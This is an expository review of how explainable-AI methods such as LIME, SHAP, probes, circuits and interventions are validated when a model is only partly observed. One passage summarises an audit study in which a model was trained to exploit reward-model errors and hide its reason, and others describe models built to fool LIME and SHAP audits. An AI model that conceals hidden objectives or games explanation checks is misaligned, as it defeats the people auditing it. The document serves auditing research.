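# Validating explanation methods in explainable AI when the model is only partly observed

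## What explanation methods observe, infer and claim

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways for people to find out why an AI model produces its outputs. People need these methods because modern models learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody writes down the rules they follow. A bank may use a model to turn several dozen facts about a loan applicant into a risk score, yet the engineers who trained it cannot tell from its parameters why one applicant scored badly. An explanation method takes a model and some observations of it and returns a statement of what drives its outputs. Validating the method means checking whether such statements are right, which is hard because the right answer is usually unknown.

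A model is a mathematical function, and training adjusts its parameters to fit a set of examples. The model's input consists of features, such as a person's age and income, the words of a sentence or the pixels of an image. Its output may be a score, the probability of a category or, for a language model, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A neural network also computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output.

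Investigators differ in how much of a model they can observe. A customer using a model over the internet sees only inputs and outputs. The model's developer can also compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes, and can record or overwrite any activation. But even the developer has measurements from only a limited number of inputs, and activations are not labelled with what each number is for. Partial observability means that the available evidence does not show everything the explanation is about, so explanation methods infer the rest.

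### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution scores each input feature for its contribution to one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP measures how much the model's expected output changes when one more feature value becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the features could become known.

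LIME's linear model is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original and that people read as its explanation. A surrogate can also cover a model's whole behaviour, like a decision tree trained to imitate a neural network. Lundberg and Lee treat every explanation of a prediction as a model itself, so on their view one can always ask how well the explanation approximates the original.

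Other methods examine the network's internals. A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a property from another model's activations. For example, they might record a language model's activations on film reviews, train a probe to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones, and measure its accuracy on reviews left out of its training. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They find circuits using interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal activation. For example, they might switch off a component and check whether the behaviour persists.

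A language model can also give its own account of its reasons, when a user asks or in its chain of thought, the working that many models write out before answering. This text is also an output and needs explaining as much as the answer does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly separates explanations of a whole language-model system, which may draw on its chain of thought, from explanations of why the network inside it assigns the probabilities it does.

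### A worked example with two features

Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and returns a score of 0 when both are absent. Adding A alone raises the score by 2, and adding B alone raises it by 1. With both present the score is 3.5, which is 0.5 more than the two separate increases combined. There are at least three reasonable ways to state how much each feature contributed.

| Procedure | A | B | Sum | Question it answers |
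|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one feature to nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | What does this feature do by itself? |
| Remove one feature from the pair | 3.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 | 4 | What would the score lose without this feature? |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | (2 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.25 | (1 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 | 3.5 | How can the features share out the whole score? |

Adding features one at a time misses the extra half point, and removing them one at a time counts it twice. The Shapley average splits it evenly. All three rows are correct, and measuring the model more carefully would not change them. The even split, a quarter of a point each, comes from a convention about fairness between A and B, not from the model. An engineer who wants to know how many points would be lost by dropping B should use 1.5, even though 1.25 comes from the more sophisticated method.

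*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods all work by removing features and differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. The table varies only the last of these. What counts as "absent" matters just as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, so its output at (1, 1) is 1. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, gives each feature a half when the baseline is (0, 0). It gives the whole amount to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0), since only that feature has changed.

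Disagreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong, at least until both are shown to target the same quantity. Methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Four kinds of claim

The scores in the table describe a model's output, but people often use them to support statements about something else. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) attributes some misreading to the fact that explanations often do not mean what one would intuitively expect. An explanation may be a claim about how the model's output responds to its inputs, about associations in the data, about the model's internal mechanism, or about what would happen in the world.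 Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

A small experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, separates the model's response from the associations in the data. They trained a linear model on US health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed two versions of Shapley values. The "interventional" version fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. It gave BMI a score of exactly zero, which correctly describes the model's response, because changing a person's BMI cannot change the output of a model that doesn't use it as an input. The "observational" version fills in unknown features with values that tend to accompany the known ones. It gave BMI a nonzero score because BMI correlates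 with features the model does use. That score is false as a statement about the model's response but informative about associations, and an auditor could use it to look for a model that depends, through correlated features, on a sensitive attribute its developers had excluded.

Chen and colleagues then showed that which version does better depends on the test. On a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-ranked, and the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much further than the observational one did. On gene-expression data, they simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

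Claims about data carry a further risk because the explanation depends on the particular model used. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictive behaviour could receive substantially different attributions, especially when one was tree-based and the other linear. Such differences need not be a problem when the claim concerns one model, since two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, but they are a problem when the claim concerns the data, because the same data have then produced different answers.

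Claims about internal mechanism need evidence from inside the network, and this evidence varies in strength. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If a probe on one layer's activations predicts refusals accurately, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If researchers then overwrite those activations and the refusal rate changes, they have evidence of a causal effect under the conditions they tested, but they still cannot say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

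The same gap exists for a model's own account of its reasons. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers cases where a cue in the prompt has influenced a model's answer. The cue may be easy to read from the activations simply because its words are in the prompt, so finding it there does not show that it contributed to the model's explanation.

Claims about the world go furthest beyond the evidence. Suppose an attribution shows that the number of open bank accounts counted against a loan applicant. Lowering that number while holding everything else fixed would improve her score. But actually closing an account may change other facts about her, and it may not make her more likely to repay. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) states that XAI by default explains the model, not the world. Sarpong and Commey add that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which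 authors rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

In *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that explanations do have a ground truth, the causal model of the system, and that researchers should try to discover it. He proves that the true causal model would be enough to answer every explanatory question, but this helps less than it seems to, because he defines an accurate answer as one that agrees with that model. He acknowledges that the model is hard to obtain in practice. This is less of a problem for claims about mechanism than for claims about the world, because a researcher with full access can intervene on any activation in a network but has no comparable control over loan applicants.

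### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does, and plausibility is how closely it agrees with human judgement. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two, which could have serious consequences. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to reflect the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind the judge could receive.

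Either property can occur without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation looked absurd, but it revealed a real flaw. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

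Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its answer. So a user study can show that an explanation is useful without showing that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. That seems right, except when researchers have built the model so that they know in advance how it works.

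*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) supports this distinction with experiments on training methods meant to steer models away from shortcuts. Some of the methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their faithfulness to the model. Another could make a model more robust to a shortcut while making its explanations less faithful. Even when an explanation is faithful, the model may be relying on the wrong evidence, as the newsgroup classifier was.

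Researchers do not observe a model's decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the resulting verdicts can vary across tasks and models. Evaluators can avoid some of this confusion by specifying what an explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a form of accuracy, which an evaluator can assess only against a definite claim. For example, the BMI score is accurate or inaccurate depending on whether the claim concerns the data or the model's response. Jacovi and Goldberg would also make the verdict a matter of degree, because every explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and a strict pass-or-fail standard would fail nearly every method.

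### Four ways an explanation can be wrong

The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of failure: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability and claim mismatch. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people.

Estimation error is the gap between the quantity a method targets and the value it returns from finite, noisy measurements. With many features, there are too many orders to try them all, so practical versions of SHAP sample some of them. In the two-feature example, the Shapley values are 2.25 and 1.25, but sampling a single order would return either (2, 1.5) or (2.5, 1). Sampling more orders reduces this error.

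More sampling does not fix misspecification, in which even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the model badly. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example of this limitation in their own method, LIME. It can explain an image classifier only by weighting patches of the picture for or against a label. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which weights on patches cannot express.

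Different explanations may also fit the same evidence perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two internal nodes each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. If either node is switched off, the other still reproduces the network's behaviour exactly. One researcher could therefore report a circuit through one node and a second researcher a circuit through the other, with equally good evidence from the outputs. This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence does not pick out a single explanation, and the paper regards it as the deepest of the four problems.

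Claim mismatch means measuring one quantity and reporting it as evidence about another. In the standard case, researchers train a probe to predict a concept from a network's activations, then present its success as proof that the network computes the concept. The measurement may be flawless, but it does not prove this, because probes can beat chance even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They can do so because much of the information is already present in the input.

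Researchers need to know which of these problems has occurred, because the remedies differ and can work against each other. Allowing more complicated explanations reduces misspecification, but it also admits more candidates that fit the same evidence, which can worsen non-identifiability. Intervening on single components can sometimes distinguish the candidates. In the two-node network, for example, forcing one node on while the input is off turns the output on, which a circuit containing only the other node fails to predict. To fix a claim mismatch, the researcher has to measure the quantity the claim is about or make a weaker claim.

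## Recording what can be observed of the model

To check a suspected claim mismatch or choose between two rival circuits, an investigator needs another measurement, which she can take only if she has the necessary access to the model. Validation therefore starts with a written record of what she observed, on which inputs, and on which version of the model.

It is safer to list what can be observed of the model than to rely on auditors' usual labels of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which are too loose. "Grey-box", for example, has at least three meanings. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses it for seeing a model's scores as well as its decisions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for access that includes some internal activations and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it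 further). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for the access of a company that holds the logs and prompts of a system it has deployed but not the model's weights, the parameters set in training.

| What the investigator has | What she can do | What she cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Logged inputs and outputs | Compare recorded cases; train a mimic | How the output would respond to an unrecorded input |
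| Queries | Run LIME and SHAP; search for changes that reverse a decision | Which components produce the output; whether a behaviour never occurs |
| Gradients | Run Integrated Gradients; search efficiently for failures | What an internal component does when someone changes it |
| Activations, with interventions | Train probes; test circuits | How the model came to work this way |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to possible sources | Whether the model uses what those examples taught |

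Someone who can overwrite a model's activations can normally also compute gradients and send queries. Access to training data is separate from these abilities. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rule of Thumb* that, under Article 74(12) of the EU AI Act, regulators may see the data used to train and test a high-risk system but normally cannot put new inputs to it.

### From logged predictions to training data

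An investigator who has only logged predictions is limited to comparing recorded cases. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) presents a method for doing this, Cohort Shapley, and applies it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. To explain one defendant's score, the method narrows the recorded defendants to those who resemble him on one feature, then on a second as well, and tracks how the group's average score changes at each step. It averages these changes over every possible order of the features, as SHAP does. Cohort Shapley is the only one of the eight methods the paper compares that needs no access to the model.

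The scores describe associations. One of Mase and colleagues' test cases has three features, each either 0 or 1, and a function equal to the first feature minus twice the second. Seven of the eight possible combinations occur equally often, and (1, 1, 0) never occurs. For the case (0, 0, 0), narrowing the group from all seven to the three whose third feature is 0 raises the average output from −3/7 to −1/3. The third feature therefore gets some credit, although the function does not use it. Mase and colleagues count this as an advantage, because COMPAS did not take race as an input and they wanted to know how race was associated with its scores. But comparing logged cases cannot show how a COMPAS score would change if someone changed an input.

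Queries make that test possible. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, since the outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), current third-party evaluations typically have only this black-box access. The form of the output also limits what auditors can observe. If a lender's interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", a change that cuts an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6 may not change the output.

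Queries have other limits. Methods that mix feature values from different people can create impossible inputs, such as a person who finished school before being born, and the model's output for such an input may reveal little about how it treats real people. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that an outsider cannot separate a model from the filters around it. An outsider also cannot prove from a finite number of queries that a behaviour never occurs without further assumptions. The provider may also replace the model between queries. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an outside investigator can keep transcripts, timestamps and the version name the provider reports, but usually cannot verify that she is examining the model that produced the original output. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped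 link between an output and the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

Gradients mainly add precision, since an investigator can already estimate a slope by changing an input slightly and comparing outputs. Casper and colleagues describe several black-box attacks as inefficient versions of this. Exact gradients make it much more efficient to find inputs on which a model fails. But a slope describes only very small changes. Where an output has levelled off, a feature's gradient may be close to zero even though removing the feature would change the output a great deal. Integrated Gradients is meant to avoid this problem.

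Activations support claims about what happens inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor may worry that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. If she sees only outputs, her evidence against this is limited to conversations in which the answers do not differ. With activations, she can also train a probe to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. Casper and colleagues argue that if the probe fails, she has stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. But the probe may fail because it is too simple to read information that the model does use. She can check further by intervening on the activations.

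None of this explains how the model came to work as it does. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) compares explaining a model without its training data to explaining a river's course without the valley it runs through. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) suggests how much the data can help. Researchers taught a model a list of 52 supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to conceal its reason for doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. All three teams with access to training data found the cause of its behavior, while the team without access did not.

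Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. The game also favoured access to data, because a small set of documents explained everything, which may not be true of a real fault. Finding suspicious documents also does not show that they affect a particular answer. The researchers tested that link by switching on and off internal patterns associated with reward-model errors, and found that these patterns caused the model to add chocolate to a recipe.

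Developers may withhold or destroy training data, and Sarkar notes that even when the data is available, nobody can read it all. He calculated that a thousand people would need nearly four years, at eight hours a day, to read the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

### Why the weights are not enough

A researcher with access to every weight still has to choose which inputs to run, which components to examine and which interventions to make. In the two-node network described earlier, a researcher who switches off one node at a time sees no change and might conclude that neither node matters, although switching off both would stop the network's output. Twenty components can be switched off in more than a million combinations, and a large language model has far more components.

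In a 2022 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez compared such samples to snapshots of a landscape. Each snapshot may show flat ground even if the pieces together make up a mountain. The same problem affects the choice of inputs. Developers' own teams have the deepest technical access, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

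Some evidence also disappears before anyone looks at it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence about an AI system by how quickly it is lost. Activations disappear fastest, because the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The full text given to the model, including any retrieved documents, is next and is usually lost unless someone has logged it. Weights and training data last longest, but outsiders can rarely access them. A developer who reruns an old request may get a different answer, because the sampling is random or the retrieved documents have changed. The record should therefore include the complete input, the sampling settings and any activations that a later claim will rely on, all saved when the request is first run.

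### Explaining a mimic instead

Investigators who have only logs often want the scores that LIME or SHAP would give. The standard workaround is to train a second model, a mimic, on the recorded inputs and outputs. They can query the mimic as often as they like, and they report its explanation as an explanation of the original system. That explanation only approximates the mimic, which itself only approximates the system.

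Rawal and colleagues examined the workaround by repeating an audit of Amazon by the news organisation The Markup. Its journalists had collected the first and second products that Amazon recommended for each of many searches. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which of the two Amazon ranked first, and then applied SHAP. The most important feature was whether the product was one of Amazon's own brands, followed by its reviews. Rawal and colleagues trained four more mimics. The Markup's mimic predicted 69% of test pairs correctly, and the others between 69% and 72%. Amazon's brand was the most important feature in all five, which supports the audit's main finding, but the ranking of the other features depended on which mimic was used.

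This can happen when two features always have the same value in the logs. One mimic may use only the first feature and another only the second, and the two will agree on every recorded case. SHAP queries each mimic with the two features set to different values. That combination never occurred, so the training data did not determine how either mimic would respond to it. Even when both mimics fit closely, equal accuracy does not show which explanation is right. The Amazon mimics did not fit closely. Each got about three pairs in ten wrong, so they may also have disagreed about recorded pairs.

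Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign low confidence to conclusions drawn from stand-in models. They imagine an AI financial assistant that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Its developer can trace the fault to corrupted training examples. A regulator working with a stand-in model can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the assistant's model or in its inputs.

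### Rule of Thumb

In August 2026 Rawal and colleagues published Rule of Thumb (RoT), which uses the same kind of logs but never queries a model on an unrecorded input. RoT treats a feature as important if knowing its value helps predict the system's output.

The method starts with a set of recorded inputs x and the system's outputs C(x). Each feature j has its own function f_j, which turns the feature's value into a number. For any set J of known features, RoT estimates the output by adding up their numbers:

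C(x) ≈ F( G + sum of f_j(x_j) over the features j in J )

The constant G gives the estimate when nothing is known about a case. F leaves the total unchanged if the output is a quantity, and converts it into a probability if the output is a yes-or-no decision.

Training adjusts G and the functions so that the estimate works as well as possible for every subset of features. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, usually too many to try, so each training step randomly keeps each feature with probability p and hides the rest, a technique called dropout. RoT needs one output from the system for each recorded case, however many features there are.

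Hiding features during training can leave one best set of scores where several would otherwise fit equally well. In a small example, two features always agree, taking the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the system returns the first. When both features are 1, the output is also 1. If training always showed both features, scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) would fit this case equally well. If training hides each feature half the time, the scores must also work when only one is visible, and giving each feature two thirds minimizes the squared error. The estimate is then a third too low with one feature visible and a third too high with both. Rawal and colleagues show that the best solution is unique provided the functions meet certain mathematical conditions.

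A score therefore measures how far, on average, someone should revise their estimate of the output after learning the feature's value, not how far the output would move if the value changed. Both features in the example score two thirds, but changing the second would not affect the output. RoT needs only logs but does not support causal claims, and Rawal and colleagues say that it works by observing associations. Like Cohort Shapley, it can also score attributes that the system never received. Rawal and colleagues used this ability to check whether a language model's choice of CVs was associated with candidates' race, gender or politics, and found negligible scores for all three.

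RoT is also misspecified when features interact, because it cannot represent interactions. For example, if a system outputs yes exactly when two independent, evenly split yes-or-no features differ, neither feature alone helps predict the output, and both score zero even though together they determine it.

RoT does not query a mimic about cases that never occurred, but its sum is still a simple model fitted to the system's outputs, and its scores depend on choices such as the shape of the functions and the value of p. Rawal and colleagues' description of RoT as explaining a system directly, with no mimic, is therefore only partly true. In the Amazon audit, its results matched the earlier finding that Amazon's own brands mattered most. They also gave weight to whether Amazon was the seller, which the mimics had not shown. Nobody outside Amazon can check this result against the real ranking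 system, so it is best treated as a lead to investigate.

#### How well it performed

The main comparison used a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. Law students had marked the passages they thought decided each case. Rawal and colleagues dropped cases with very short passages. They also dropped cases the model got wrong, because the students had been explaining the real judgment. They fitted RoT to the model's predictions on 401 of the remaining cases and compared explanations on the other 101. Their measure is roughly the chance that a marked passage scores higher than an unmarked one, with longer passages counting for more.

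| Method | Agreement with law students | Model queries per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RoT | 0.77 | None beyond the logged predictions |
| SHAP | 0.74 | 500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | Needs gradients |
| LIME | 0.62 | 5,000 |
| Random scores | 0.47 | None |

RoT's lead over SHAP is small, and on a second measure it shrinks to 0.77 against 0.76. The scores also measure plausibility, because the students marked what persuaded them and not what drove the model. To handle text, RoT needs a numerical representation of each token, and in this test it took those representations from the model it was explaining, which an outsider with only logs could not do. In a second test, closer to an outsider's position, Rawal and colleagues classified 1,600 film reviews with GPT-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model available only through an interface, and took the token representations from a separate public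 model. RoT's agreement with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random scores.

The reduction in queries is much clearer. At the default settings, explaining all 101 legal cases takes 50,500 queries with SHAP and 505,000 with LIME. Without a graphics processor, the first RoT explanation took 1,160 seconds, nearly all of it training, and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per case. RoT and SHAP take about the same time for a single explanation, so RoT's advantage depends on having many predictions to explain.

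Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease. RoT assigned age almost no importance, while SHAP and LIME assigned it some. The researchers count this against SHAP and LIME. That is fair if the explanations are meant to describe diabetes, but not if they are meant to describe the model, since a model can respond to an input that is uncorrelated with the outcome.

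### When the provider supplies the explanation

Often the investigator receives the explanation from the organisation that runs the model, and that organisation may prefer one answer to another. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, discuss a bank that has refused a loan to a customer who suspects discrimination. They argue that the bank does not need to falsify anything, because it can choose among many defensible explanations.

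The bank can choose the explanation algorithm and its settings. When Bordt and colleagues applied four algorithms to one model's prediction for one person, the algorithms ranked different features as most important. The bank can also choose between models that perform equally well. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP explained them differently even for a case where their predictions matched. The bank can also choose the reference data, the population with which SHAP compares the applicant. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, give the bank even more choice. On a German credit dataset with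 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of them for each applicant.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that checking such an explanation is hardly worth the effort. An examiner must be able to query the model even to confirm that the explanation has anything to do with it, and with that access she would learn more by testing the model directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. This argument is persuasive for a regulator looking for discrimination. It is less helpful to a single applicant, who wants to know about her own case and cannot run the tests. Direct testing also has all the limits of query access, and Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on what an examiner can establish by querying.

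A provider can also deliberately deceive. Mase and colleagues recount that in 2020 Slack and colleagues demonstrated that a model could treat real people unfairly and still appear fair in LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods depend on artificial inputs, and the model behaved differently on those.

Methods that use only real cases avoid this trick. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt models of this kind, which secretly based their decisions on race or gender, and ran ten experiments. RoT identified the sensitive feature as the most important in more than 89% of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them. LIME and SHAP did so in no more than 5% of cases, with one exception. The test suits RoT, because each model applied a simple rule based on the sensitive feature to real people. RoT's reliability also depends on which cases the logs include. If a lender provides records of male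 applicants only, gender never varies and cannot receive a meaningful score, however the model uses it.

*ExpProof* (2025) responds to Bordt and colleagues with cryptography. The provider makes a commitment that binds it to one model for all inputs. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing the model, that a predefined algorithm produced the explanation. A bank could no longer switch models or algorithms to suit each customer. It could still choose a convenient model before committing, and if that model was built to fool LIME, a correctly computed LIME explanation would mislead.

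## Measuring the error in an estimated explanation

A cryptographic proof can confirm that a bank ran the explanation algorithm it promised, but the algorithm's output is still an estimate, and the proof doesn't show how far off the estimate is. An investigator who can intervene on the model can find out how large the error is likely to be and where it comes from.

### Recovering effects from interventions

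A language model has no output that shows how much one of its components contributed to an answer. An investigator has to change the component and see how the output moves. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes many experiments of this kind in one form:

y = Ax + w

Here x is the list of effects the investigator wants to know, one for each component, rather than the model's input. Each row of A lists how strongly one intervention perturbs each component. The list y holds the measured changes in output, each divided by the size of the intervention so that large and small interventions are comparable. The term w is the part of y that the sum of the separate effects doesn't predict.

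Suppose the components are two attention heads, units that carry information from one position in a text to another. Their true effects are 3 and 1, but the investigator does not know this. If she pushes both heads up by one unit and w is zero, the output changes by 4, the sum of the two effects. Effects of 2 and 2, or 4 and 0, would give the same result. Repeating the intervention on more prompts would make the 4 more precise without ruling out any of these pairs. She needs a different intervention, such as pushing the first head up by one unit and the second down by one unit, which changes the output by 2. Only effects of 3 and 1 have a sum of 4 and a difference of 2.

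She could also have changed one head at a time. Activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, usually works this way. It needs a separate intervention for every component, but fewer joint interventions can be enough if only a few components matter. Erramilli tested this on a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on artificial sequences, with 32 places to intervene. Four of the places accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. Twelve joint interventions were enough to find them and to predict the results of new interventions with an R² of 0.935, where R² is the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. A method that did not assume a few effects dominate needed 32 interventions to do as well, as many as there were places.

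### Choosing the size of an intervention

The equation treats the output as changing in proportion to the push, which is roughly true only for small pushes. If x stands for the slope of the output at the starting point, Erramilli shows that the error in one measurement has a limit:

|w| ≤ (L/2) · e · d² + t/e + s

The first part comes from curvature. L limits how sharply the output can curve, e is the size of the intervention, and d² is the average squared distance the intervention moves the activations when e is 1. The slope at the starting point predicts the output less accurately as the intervention moves the activations further away. In the second part, t is the error in the raw change in output, for instance from rounding in the model's arithmetic. The investigator divides that change by e, so a very small e magnifies the error. The last part, s, is the sampling error that remains after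 the division. Running the original and altered versions on the same prompts reduces it, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels.

Suppose the first two parts of the error are e and 0.01/e, where e is the size of the push. Their total is smallest at e = 0.1, where each part is 0.1 and the total is 0.2. The total rises to 1.01 at both e = 1 and e = 0.01, so a push ten times too large is as bad as one ten times too small. In general, the best size is the square root of 2t/(Ld²), which makes the two parts equal. Investigators rarely know L or t, and Erramilli did not estimate them, so the formula is mainly a reason to try several sizes.

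This limit applies to the slope. The effect of removing a head altogether also depends on curvature, so tiny pushes can't test a claim about that effect, however precisely they measure the slope.

### Checking gradient estimates

With access to gradients, an investigator can use attribution patching to estimate every component's effect at once, multiplying each component's gradient by the planned change in its activation instead of running the interventions one by one. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compare these estimates with the results of real interventions and divide the error into a curvature term and a usually smaller remainder. Computing the curvature term means differentiating the gradient again in the direction of the change, and takes about three times as long as computing the gradient alone.

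Dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate gives a reliability score. For example, if the gradient predicts a rise of 0.4 and the curvature term is −0.3, the score is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.1. Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every component and correcting only the doubtful ones. For large changes, they split the correction into several steps. With five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

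The correction has to use the curvature of the whole path from the component to the output. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component alone, but Zhang and Wang found that the two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their score does not guarantee accuracy, because it leaves out the remainder. Their estimated limit on the remainder held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

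A remedy that takes less work is to calibrate the gradient estimates against a few real interventions. In Erramilli's small transformer, the gradients overestimated the effect of large interventions because the output levelled off. Erramilli multiplied all the estimated effects by a single number, called a gain, chosen to fit some of the measured responses. He then tested the result on interventions held out from the fitting. At the larger of two intervention sizes, the average held-out R² rose from 0.818 to 0.960. Estimating the effects afresh from interventions gave 0.969, and calibrating with only eight interventions gave 0.948.

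The gain also worked on batches of sequences that Erramilli had not used to fit it, with an average R² of 0.959. But all these results come from one trained model. The gain changed with the size of the intervention, so anyone using the method would need to calibrate it at the size they care about.

Held-out interventions should also combine the components in new ways. If an irrelevant component always changes along with an important one, the measurements cannot show which matters, and a test that also changes them together will not reveal whether the explanation credits the wrong one.

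### When effects do not add up

A gain rescales effects but cannot create one that appears only when two components change together. The two-feature model in the opening section has such an effect. Its score is 2A + B + 0.5AB, where A and B are 1 when present and 0 when absent, and no formula without the product AB gives all four scores correctly. Adding a term for each pair fixes this, but the number of terms grows quickly, and 64 components need 2,016 pair terms in addition to the 64 separate effects.

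Erramilli found that pair terms mattered in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each prompt mentions two people, such as Alice and Bob, and stops just before naming the person Alice gives something to, so the natural next word is "Bob". Earlier research had identified three attention heads that promote the correct name and two that suppress names other heads are already copying. Erramilli disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured how much higher the model scored "Bob" than "Alice".

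Disabling the promoting heads cut this lead by 0.304, and disabling the suppressing heads raised it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, disabling both groups would raise the lead by 1.966. It rose by only 0.136, because the suppressing heads have much less to suppress when the promoting heads are disabled. On held-out combinations of disabled heads, a model with a separate effect for each group had an R² of 0.752. Giving every head its own effect raised R² only to 0.759, but adding one term for the interaction between the two groups raised it to 0.887. This prediction test used only one sentence template.

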